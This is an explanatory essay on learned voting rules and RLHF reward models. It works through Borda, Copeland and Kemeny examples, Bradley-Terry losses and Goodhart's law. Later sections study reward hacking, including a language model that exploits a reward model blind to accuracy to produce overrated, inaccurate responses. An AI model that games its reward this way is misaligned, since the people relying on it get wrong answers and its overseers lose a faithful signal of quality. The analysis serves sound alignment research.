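# Learned ranking and voting rules: how training losses diverge from the axioms they stand in for

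## Voting rules, axioms and training losses

Preference aggregation turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice, as in an election. Social choice theory, the field that studies it, dates to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about which candidate a set of ranked ballots should elect. Modern theorists write down axioms, which are properties a good procedure should have, such as "if everyone prefers A to B, rank A above B". They then prove which procedures satisfy these axioms on every possible set of ballots.

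Machine-learning systems now aggregate preferences too. Some researchers train neural networks to act as voting rules. Developers of language models ask people which of two responses is better, fit a model that scores every response, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In both cases, the training algorithm minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data and changes smoothly as the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters. The axioms usually appear nowhere in the loss, and the model that minimises it may break them. Some of these failures occur even at the exact minimum, so better training cannot remove them. Others appear only when somebody optimises a system hard against the learned ranking.

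### Four rules on seven ballots

The sets of voters and alternatives are fixed and finite. A ranking orders all the alternatives from best to worst, here without ties. A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. A voting rule is a function that assigns a non-empty set of winners to every possible profile. Voting rules are one kind of aggregation rule. Other kinds include functions that return a ranking or a set of scores, and functions that start from pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings.

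Here is a profile with seven voters and four alternatives. It is a smaller version of a 21-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, with the same four rankings.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects the alternative that the most voters rank first. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative ranked below it by each voter, so with four alternatives a first place earns three points and a last place earns none. Copeland's rule gives an alternative one point for each alternative it beats in a head-to-head majority vote. Kemeny's rule elects the top alternative in the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair the other way.

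| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality score | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Borda score | 9 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Copeland score | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

So Plurality elects A, Borda elects B and Copeland elects C. Kemeny's rule also elects C. Its ranking is C, B, D, A, which sides with the majority on each of the six pairs and so collects the fewest disagreements possible: 14, out of 42 judgements that the seven voters make between them. (The Borda order, B, C, A, D, collects 16.)

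The case for A is weak, since four of the seven voters rank it last. The choice between B and C is disputed, and theorists still disagree about it, as Borda and Condorcet did. C beats B by four votes to three, but all seven voters put B above D, while only five put C above D. Copeland's rule counts victories and ignores their size, so it picks C. The Borda count adds up each candidate's votes across all the pairwise contests, so it picks B, whose larger win over D makes up for its narrow loss to C.

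### The axioms

An axiom is a property that an aggregation rule must have for every profile or every related pair of profiles. Six axioms are relevant here.

- Anonymity: if the voters swap ballots among themselves, the winners stay the same.
- Neutrality: if one renames the alternatives throughout the profile, the new winners are the old winners under their new names.
- Pareto optimality, or unanimity: if every voter prefers x to y, then y does not win. A rule that returns a ranking must place x above y.
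- The Condorcet principle: if one alternative beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, it is the only winner. Such an alternative is a Condorcet winner.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can express that ranking, the rule returns it.
- Independence: suppose x wins and y loses at one profile. At any other profile where each voter orders x and y as before, y still does not win.

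Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, state all of these axioms except pairwise majority consistency (PMC), for rules that return winners. PMC comes from Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, who work with rules that return rankings. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, omit its clause about what the model can express, which makes the axiom stricter. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, use the abbreviation PMC for the Condorcet principle, which concerns only the top place.

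All seven voters prefer B to D, so Pareto optimality rules out D as the winner. C is the Condorcet winner, but neither Plurality nor Borda elects it, so both violate the Condorcet principle. The pairwise majorities form the ranking C, B, D, A, and a model that can express this ranking must return it to satisfy pairwise majority consistency.

Independence is the least intuitive of the six. Suppose the two voters with the ranking B, D, C, A move D below C and now submit B, C, D, A. No voter has changed their ranking of B relative to C, yet C's Borda score rises from 13 to 15 while B's stays at 14, so the Borda winner switches from B to C. The result between B and C therefore depends on where voters rank D, even though D had no chance of winning.

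No theorist regards all six axioms as compulsory. Arrow took his conditions to be value judgements, and defenders of the Borda count knowingly accept that it violates the Condorcet principle. But all four rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality on every profile, as Hornischer and Terzopoulou point out, and it is hard to think of a reason to give these three up.

### Arrow's theorem

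Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951. It covers functions that assign a collective ranking to every possible profile, with at least three alternatives and at least two voters. The only such functions that satisfy both Pareto optimality and independence are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking always follows the strict preferences of one particular voter. Independence, in its form for rankings, means that the collective order of two alternatives depends only on how the voters order those two.

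The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with Condorcet's example of three voters whose rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies Pareto optimality and independence, and there is no dictator, but here it produces a cycle rather than a ranking. Arrow showed that every other method has some problem of this kind.

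The theorem applies to any function that turns voters' rankings into a collective ranking, including a learned one. A neural network that scores the alternatives is such a function, because sorting its scores gives a collective ranking. No architecture, dataset or loss can therefore produce a non-dictatorial network that satisfies both conditions on every profile, so a designer who penalises breaches of both is looking for a compromise.

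This conclusion has two equally important limits. First, the theorem sets no bound on how often a rule must fail, and rules differ a good deal in how often they do. With three voters and three alternatives, according to earlier work that Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite, an anonymous rule satisfies independence between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time. Second, the theorem does not excuse failures on other axioms. The Borda count always satisfies anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality together, so a trained network that violates any of these does worse on that axiom than a rule simple enough to compute by hand.

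### Two kinds of learned rule

The first kind is a network that maps a whole profile to winners. Hornischer and Terzopoulou build theirs in three stages. An encoder writes the profile as a vector of zeros and ones. Each position on each ballot becomes a block of the vector, with a 1 for the alternative ranked there and 0s for the others. In their largest setting, with up to 77 voters and seven alternatives, the vector has 3,773 entries. The network computes one number per alternative from this vector, and a sigmoid function converts each number to a value p between 0 and 1. A decoder then selects every alternative with p above 0.5 as a winner.

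To train the network, they draw random profiles and compute the winners under a known rule, such as Borda. Each alternative gets a label t, which is 1 if it wins and 0 if it does not. On the seven ballots above, Borda gives the labels 0, 1, 0, 0. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ [ t · ln p + (1 − t) · ln(1 − p) ]

The sum is over the alternatives, and training averages it over profiles. It falls towards zero as the values p approach the labels, and it has no term for any of the six axioms.

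The second kind is a reward model, a learned function r that gives each alternative a score. Here the alternatives are responses to prompts, and the data are judgements of the form "a is better than b". The usual starting point is a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had done so in 1929). It assumes that a person prefers a to b with probability

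e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Fitting the scores means making the observed judgements as probable as possible. The negative logarithm of the expression above is ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), and adding this up over all judgements gives the Bradley–Terry loss:

L(r) = Σ n(a ≻ b) · ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Here n(a ≻ b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. A judgement adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.05 if it scores the preferred response three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores that response three points lower. More confident errors therefore add more to the loss. On the seven ballots, the pair B and C contributes three terms that fall as B's score rises above C's and four that fall as C's rises above B's. B's score also enters its comparisons with A and D, so changing it to fit one pair affects the others.

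Two technical issues recur. First, the loss may have no minimum. If all voters agree on everything, stretching the scores further apart always lowers the loss. Ge and colleagues therefore take the rule's output to be any ranking that comes from parameters arbitrarily close to optimal. Second, the model may be unable to express every ranking. In the simplest case, r is linear. A fixed list of numbers, called a feature vector, describes each response, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. With a single feature, such a model can only rank responses by that feature or in the reverse order.

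*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how reward modelling also departs from the classical setting. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and each voter can rank them all. In RLHF, the alternatives are all possible pairs of prompt and response. Each evaluator compares a few of them, with no guarantee about which ones, and the reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared. An axiom can therefore apply only to the comparisons in the data or to unseen responses as well, and a model may satisfy the first version but violate the second.

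With many evaluators, unanimous agreement on a comparison becomes rare, so a rule that can override it rarely does. Hollender and Kraiczy address this by treating written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters, each of which ranks a pair of responses. Three such voters are often unanimous, and overriding them looks bad because the model then gives the higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

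### The loss as a voting rule

Once the model class and the data are fixed, the loss determines which ranking is selected, so choosing a loss is in effect choosing a voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) organises its review of learned auctions, voting rules and language-model training around this idea, treating loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

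Replacing the term ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) in the Bradley–Terry loss with one that equals 1 when r(b) exceeds r(a) and 0 otherwise turns the sum into a count of disagreements between the scores and the voters. Any scores that minimise this count (ties aside) order the alternatives as Kemeny's rule does, which puts C first on the seven ballots. With the original logarithmic term and unrestricted scores, B comes first, because the Bradley–Terry loss then reproduces the Borda order. The ballots and the form of the sum are the same in both cases, so the winner changes only because the two losses penalise disagreements differently.

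An and colleagues say that a loss "implements" a voting rule when the exact minimiser of the loss, over the whole population of comparisons, matches that rule among the rankings that the model can express. Their claim does not extend to what a particular training run finds from a finite sample. The restriction to expressible rankings matters because the voting rule depends on both the loss and the model class. For example, the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies Pareto optimality in their summary table, but Ge and colleagues prove that it can fail when the reward model is linear. The two results are compatible because the table's entry describes Borda-like scoring by a model free to give each alternative any score.

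### From an axiom to something trainable

One obstacle to training directly on the axioms is the number of profiles, since an axiom covers all of them. Seven voters ranking four alternatives can already produce 24^7 profiles, or about 4.6 billion. In Hornischer and Terzopoulou's largest setting, there are about 10^285.

Many axioms, including anonymity, neutrality and independence, also compare what a rule does at one profile with what it does at another, whereas Pareto optimality and the Condorcet principle can be checked from the ballots and winners of a single profile. A labelled example in ordinary training contains only one profile and its correct winners, so it provides no comparison between profiles. An and Du offer this mismatch as one plausible reason why networks that imitate a rule's winners need not satisfy its axioms.

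The last obstacle is that winning is discrete. The training algorithm uses gradients: it computes how the loss would change under a tiny change to each parameter, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change almost never changes who wins. A loss that depends only on the winner therefore has zero slope nearly everywhere, with jumps where the winner changes, so the algorithm has no direction to move in.

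Designers get around these problems by using substitutes for the axioms. Pareto optimality, for example, is a yes-or-no property of the whole rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou first turn it into a degree. Among the profiles where all voters agree on how to rank some pair of alternatives, the degree is the share on which the rule respects the axiom, and the violation rate is the rest. A single bad profile breaks the axiom but may leave the degree at 99.99%.

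The degree still counts discrete outcomes, so the next step replaces it with a smooth score. This score is a penalty that sums the network's value p for y over every pair where all voters prefer x to y. On the seven ballots, the only unanimous pair is B over D, so the penalty is the value that the network gives to D. The penalty has a slope everywhere, and lowering it makes D less likely to win. However, it is almost the same for a value of 0.49, which satisfies the axiom, as for 0.51, which breaks it. A smooth function that training minimises in place of the quantity one cares about is called a surrogate loss. The gap between the two is where Goodhart's law typically applies, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise it.

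Next, a random sample stands in for "all profiles". Where an axiom compares profiles, the designer samples the comparisons too: for anonymity, a handful of random reshufflings of the voters. What the sample contains then depends on how one draws it. If 77 voters rank at random and independently, the chance that they all agree on a given pair is about 1 in 10^23, so a sample of such profiles would contain practically no test of Pareto optimality. (Anonymity offers a way out of sampling altogether. One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks turns each voter's ranking into a vector and then averages these vectors, and only the average reaches the later layers, so the order of the ballots cannot matter.)

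Replacing an axiom with a substitute can change its content before training begins. Dai and Fleisig restate the Condorcet principle for scores by comparing voters' average rewards for two alternatives. Suppose three voters prefer a to b by one unit each, and two prefer b to a by two units each. A majority prefers a, but b has the higher average reward. Their version is smooth and easy to estimate, but it measures total intensity of preference, which the Condorcet principle excludes by design.

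After training, someone has to turn the scores back into a decision, by sorting them into a ranking or by declaring winners above a threshold. This restores the discreteness that the smooth loss removed, and a lower loss can then come with a worse decision, even on a single profile. With the earlier Borda labels 0, 1, 0, 0, a network that outputs 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 correctly elects B at a cross-entropy loss of 1.23. A network that outputs 0.1, 0.49, 0.1, 0.1 elects nobody, although its loss is only 1.03.

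## How optimising a proxy can lose the goal

In the last example, the network with the lower loss made the worse decision. The goal was to elect the Borda winner, and the loss was a proxy, a quantity that an algorithm can optimise in place of the goal. Researchers have analysed mathematically several ways a proxy can fail. Their work is mostly not about voting, but the results apply to any learned score. They help separate errors in a ranking caused by the loss from errors that appear when people act on the ranking.

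### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people know a later wording popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's remark is narrower because it concerns a correlation that held until somebody tried to exploit it.

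*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can lose the goal. In its basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal G, can only see a proxy M, and accepts every option whose M exceeds some threshold. Raising the threshold means optimising harder.

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Example from ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Options with high proxy values tend to have errors in their favour | The top response out of 1,000 owes part of its score to the reward model's error |
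| Extremal | Selection reaches options unlike those on which proxy and goal went together | Longer answers were better in the training data, so a reward model puts a 50-page answer first |
| Causal | Somebody raises the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal | Good essays tend to cite sources, so a bad essay moves up when its writer adds citations |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the proxy | Supporters of one candidate learn that the Borda count decides, and rank the main rival last |

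The adversarial example uses the seven ballots from before, where Borda elects B with 14 points to C's 13. If the two voters who rank the candidates C, B, D, A submit C, D, A, B instead, B's score drops to 10 and C, their first choice, wins.

Manheim and Garrabrant split the extremal kind into two. In model insufficiency, the proxy comes from too little data or too simple a model, so its errors are small where people checked it and large elsewhere. In the other kind, the true relationship between proxy and goal is different at the extremes, so even a perfect fit to ordinary cases would not help. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the four kinds tend to appear in order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A test under mild optimisation may therefore miss the later ones.

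### Random error in the score

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Let M = G + ξ, where ξ is the proxy's error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and Gaussian (their distributions are bell curves), with mean zero and variances a and b. If an option has proxy value m and goal value g, its error must be m − g. The probability density of this combination is proportional to

exp(−g²/2a) · exp(−(m − g)²/2b)

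The expression is largest where g/a = (m − g)/b. As a function of g it is again a bell curve, so its peak is also its mean, and solving for g gives

E[G | M = m] = m · a / (a + b)

The goal's expected value is the proxy value times the goal's share of the proxy's variance. When the goal and the proxy's error have equal variance, the goal's expected value is half the proxy value.

Suppose a reward model scores 100 responses, and both quality and error have variance 1. The highest score is about 3.55 on average, but the expected quality of that response is only 1.77. The best of the 100 responses has an average quality of 2.51, so selecting by score gives up some quality. With 10,000 responses, the expected quality of the top-scoring response rises to 2.72. Optimising harder therefore still helps in this model, and the only mistake would be to treat the score as the response's actual quality.

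Multiplying every score by a/(a + b) corrects that mistake. If all scores are equally noisy, this leaves the order of the responses unchanged, but a better model of the errors can change it. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the goal has variance 1 and the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A response that scores 9 then has a quality of either −1 or 19, and 19 is practically impossible. A response that scores −9 has a quality of either 1 or −19, and −19 is just as implausible, so it should rank above the response that scores 9. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such Bayesian corrections often require too much computation. The corrections are also trustworthy only if the model allows for the true source of the errors.

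### What heavy tails change

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the equation M = G + ξ, so the discrepancy ξ between the proxy M and the goal G is positive when the proxy overrates an option. They take the top fraction α of options by proxy value and measure the correlation between proxy and goal within that group as α shrinks. Under the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation goes to zero and further optimisation is useless. Under the strong form, it becomes negative and further optimisation does harm.

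If the goal and discrepancy are Gaussian, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. When the discrepancy's standard deviation is a quarter of the goal's, any trouble starts at around the top 1 in 3,000, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation. Even then the expected goal continues to rise, as the formula above implies. The correlation falls because the accepted options have nearly equal proxy values, so there is little variation in the proxy for the goal to correlate with.

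When the discrepancy between proxy and goal has a heavier tail, raising the threshold can eventually make the selected options worse. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of x, so extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus the discrepancy, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy exceeds x with a probability proportional to x⁻⁴. With a threshold of 4, an option with goal 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 3 to pass, and an option with goal 0 needs at least 4. The better option is (4/3)⁴, or 3.2, times as likely to pass. With a threshold of 40, the two need 39 and 40, and the ratio drops to 1.1. At high thresholds, good and bad options therefore pass almost equally often, and the expected goal returns to 0.5, the same as under random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case of this kind, in which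 the expected goal first increases and then drops sharply.

The correlation becomes negative because, under a power law, the average amount by which a discrepancy exceeds a threshold x grows with x. With the exponent used here, that average is x/3. When options need a proxy value above 4 to be accepted, the accepted options with goal 1 therefore have an average proxy value of 5, and those with goal 0 have 5.33. Selecting the highest proxy values within the accepted group then tends to favour worse options.

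How much this matters depends on which tail is heavier. If goal and discrepancy both follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation at the top tends to 1, and the proxy becomes excellent. If the discrepancy's tail is heavier, the strong form applies, though in one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang compute, it begins only around the top one in four million. For a bounded goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, their rule of thumb is to select no smaller a fraction of the options than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. This is about half of all options for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1%, as in picking the best of 100 responses, would require ρ = 0.99995. These figures are far too pessimistic for Gaussian errors, so a designer cannot judge from the correlation alone how hard it is safe to optimise.

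The mean and variance of the error also don't determine whether optimising a proxy will serve the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Selecting for high proxy values then drives the expected value of the goal to minus infinity. They also simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, has a true satisfaction of only 986, while the version with the highest true satisfaction reaches 56,539. They treat this toy model as only suggestive.

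Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. (Their description of the model has G = M + ξ, which reverses the sign of the discrepancy, but their results use M = G + ξ, as above.) If the two are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, then at high thresholds m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the multiplier is 0.8 when c = 0, 0.71 when c = 1, and 1 when c = −1. Dependence changes how much of a gain in the score carries over to the goal, but as long as the goal has the larger variance, the multiplier stays positive and optimising the score still improves the goal.

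With heavy tails, dependence between the goal and the discrepancy can be much worse than independence. In their second case, the goal is never below zero, and large discrepancies occur mostly where it is close to zero. For x above 1, the discrepancy exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵏ, and the expected goal above a threshold m shrinks like m⁻ᵏ. At m = 10 this is about 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3. The lighter tail, with k = 3, therefore reduces the expected goal more, the opposite of the pattern under independence. The damage depends on which options have the large errors as well as on the tails.

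The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. In the 2024 paper, "strong" means a negative correlation at the top. In the 2025 paper, "strong" means that the expected goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" means that it stays short of its maximum. The 2025 paper also adds the term "benign" for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal is still maximised. The Gaussian case is therefore weak in the first paper and benign in the second. The uniform goal with a power-law discrepancy is strong in the first and weak in the second, because its expected value settles at 0.5 rather than 0.

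Demski and Garrabrant describe a method called quantilization, which limits how much the proxy overrates the chosen option on average, whatever the tails look like. It starts from a trusted distribution of options on which the proxy's average error is at most c, keeps the top fraction f by proxy value, and picks from that fraction at random. Even if all the error is in the top fraction, the proxy overrates the choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.02, the bound is 0.2 for the top tenth and 2 for the top hundredth. The method requires someone to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c, which Demski and Garrabrant doubt is easy.

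### Goals with omitted features

A proxy can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. Increasing any attribute raises the person's utility but also uses more of a limited resource, so the attributes compete. A machine receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. It then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

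Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks content for users. Utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100. If no attribute can be negative, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In a simulation that starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility first rises, then falls below its starting level. This happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

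As long as an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum, the machine can raise the proxy by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. So if the process converges, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which this is a disaster. Utility and resource use must be continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. For every level of utility u, the set of feasible states that reach at least u must also be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns usually supply the compactness condition. It fails, for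 example, if there are two attributes and utility and resource use both equal their sum. Exchanging one attribute for the other then changes neither utility nor resource use, so the machine can increase the first forever without reducing utility.

For rankings, the low floor is the most questionable of these assumptions. If a reward model ignores accuracy, training against it can make responses completely inaccurate, but no worse than that. The theorem then predicts a loss as large as the floor permits, which may still be serious but is not unlimited.

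Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy with one that covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. This requires the machine to waste no resources and to change the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in.

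### When nobody can game a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe to optimise by any method. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) to another can raise the score on the proxy while lowering the score on the goal. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot and a house of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising its score gains the owner at least one point and loses at most the one point for the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the reverse.

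Such partial proxies stop working once policies can be random. Suppose three responses have true values 0, 1 and 3, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives the best response 45% of the time and the worst one otherwise has a higher expected value than always giving the middle response (1.35 against 1), but a lower expected score (0.9 against 1). The proxy is therefore hackable even though it ranks all three responses correctly.

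Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders the policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant. The same holds if the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal.

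Getting the order right is enough for some uses of a learned ranking but not for others. A voting rule that picks one winner from a short list needs only the order. A language model samples its responses from a distribution, so training it on expected reward also depends on how far apart the scores are, which a voter's ranking doesn't show.

However, calling a proxy hackable is a weak criticism, because the definition counts every pair of policies on which proxy and goal disagree, including pairs that no training run would ever encounter. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to actual harm. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to harm in five out of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition for proxies that correlate with the goal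 under some ordinary base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally states it, such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the base policy. The looser definition is closer to what a developer wants to know before training a language model against a reward model.

### Three sources of a gap

All these results concern what happens when an existing proxy is optimised. With a learned ranking, we must also ask how the proxy came to differ from the goal. The difference has three sources.

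A gap at the minimum remains even with unlimited training data and an algorithm that finds the exact minimum of the loss. One cause is an inconsistent surrogate, a loss whose exact minimiser does not achieve the target. On the seven ballots, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss put B first, so the loss is inconsistent if the target is to elect the Condorcet winner, C. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but convexity does not prevent this failure. The other cause is a restricted model, such as a linear reward model that cannot express the desired ranking.

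A sampling gap arises because training and testing use finitely many profiles or comparisons. More or better-chosen data reduce it. Suppose ten networks each violate an axiom on 1% of profiles, and a developer tests each on 100 random profiles. Each network has a 37% chance of showing no violations, and the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 99%. A developer who picks the network with the best record will very probably believe that the axiom always holds.

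A pressure gap grows as someone optimises harder against the finished ranking, for example by picking the highest-scoring response from a larger and larger set or by training a language model on the scores. It can be detected by keeping the ranking fixed and varying the amount of optimisation. In experiments on reward models, performance on the true goal has sometimes improved at first and then collapsed while the score kept rising.

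The four kinds of Goodhart's law only partly match these sources. Any of the four can produce a pressure gap. The developer with ten networks has a regressional problem, since choosing the best test record also selects for luck. If the sample contains no profiles of some type, such as profiles with a unanimous pair, the network's behaviour on them is unknown, and a failure there resembles the extremal kind. A restricted model's failure also resembles the extremal kind, through what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. But in their account, the simplified model fits well at first and fails once selection moves elsewhere, while a restricted reward model can misrank even the comparisons it was trained on.

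An inconsistent surrogate matches none of the four Goodhart effects. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse. Nothing collapses on the seven ballots, because the Bradley–Terry scores put B above C as soon as training ends, even if nobody ever uses them to select or train anything. The label does fit in a broad sense, since training is itself optimisation with the loss as its proxy, but it suggests the wrong remedy. Optimising less is a sensible response to a pressure gap, but stopping training early does not make an inconsistent loss consistent.

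*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the 2017 post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four categories, argues that the label is too loose even for those. It says that Goodhart's remark does not seem to be about regressional error, and that any definition wide enough to include such error becomes very broad.

The sources can also combine. A linear reward model without a feature for accuracy misranks some pairs of responses even at the exact minimum of its loss. If such pairs are rare among ordinary responses, the error has little effect at first. But a language model trained against the scores can then learn to produce the inaccurate responses that the reward model overrates, which turns a small gap at the minimum into a large pressure gap.

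## Which alternative the Bradley–Terry loss ranks first

If raters compare every pair equally often, and the model can give each alternative any score, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss put the alternatives in Borda order. This is why the loss puts B first on the seven ballots.

### Why the order is Borda's

Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so that the model predicts that a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). Let N(a, b) be the number of times raters compare a with b, and n(a ≻ b) the number of times they choose a. The pair contributes two terms to the loss, and the derivative of their sum with respect to r(a) is

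N(a, b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) − n(a ≻ b)

The first term is the number of wins over b that the model predicts for a, and the second is the number in the data. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero across a's opponents, so for every alternative a

Σ_b N(a, b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b n(a ≻ b)

Each alternative's predicted win total therefore equals its actual win total. The predictions for single pairs can still be wrong, as long as the errors for each alternative sum to zero.

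Now let N(a, b) be the same number N for every pair, and add N/2 to both sides, as if each alternative also met itself and won half the time. The left side becomes N · W(r(a)), where

W(s) = Σ_c σ(s − r(c))

and the sum includes every alternative. W is the same function for all of them and increases with s, so an alternative with more wins must have a higher score. When every voter judges every pair, the win totals are the Borda scores.

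Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for reward models. They assume unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs and add a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a minimum exists. The penalty adds a multiple of r(a) to the left side, which still increases with the score, so the order stays the same. They credit similar earlier results to Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), who did not consider what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is.

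### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so the Bradley–Terry loss puts red first.

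Solving the equations above puts red's score 0.305 above blue's, and blue's 1.241 above green's. The model then makes these predictions:

| Pair | Win rate in the data | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 77.6% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82.4% |

Each predicted win rate is off by 17.6 percentage points. With five judgements per pair, red has 2.88 predicted wins over blue instead of 2, and 4.12 over green instead of 5, so its total is still exactly 7. Three scores have only two independent differences, so they cannot match three win rates unless the third rate is the one implied by the other two. Here the fitted scores put red ahead of blue, although blue won three of their five judgements.

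Each pair has five judgements, so uneven data do not explain this result. Ge and colleagues also found violations of pairwise majority consistency when every pair had the same number of comparisons.

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two and score 0.41 higher. Including green reverses the order of their scores, although nobody ranks green first and it loses to both blue and red.

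### Majorities and average utility

Some would defend red as the winner, because all five voters rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an alternative's Borda count is its percentile within each rater's own preferences, averaged over the raters. They also prove that the Borda order matches the order by average utility under certain conditions, mainly that individual utilities deviate from the average by random amounts that are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative.

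When that condition fails, the Borda winner can lose by both standards. In one of their examples, 60% of raters value alternative a at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values c at 2. Alternative a has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for b and 2 for c) and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But b beats c by 90% to 10%, which lifts its average win rate to 0.60, against 0.57 for a, so the Bradley–Terry loss ranks b first.

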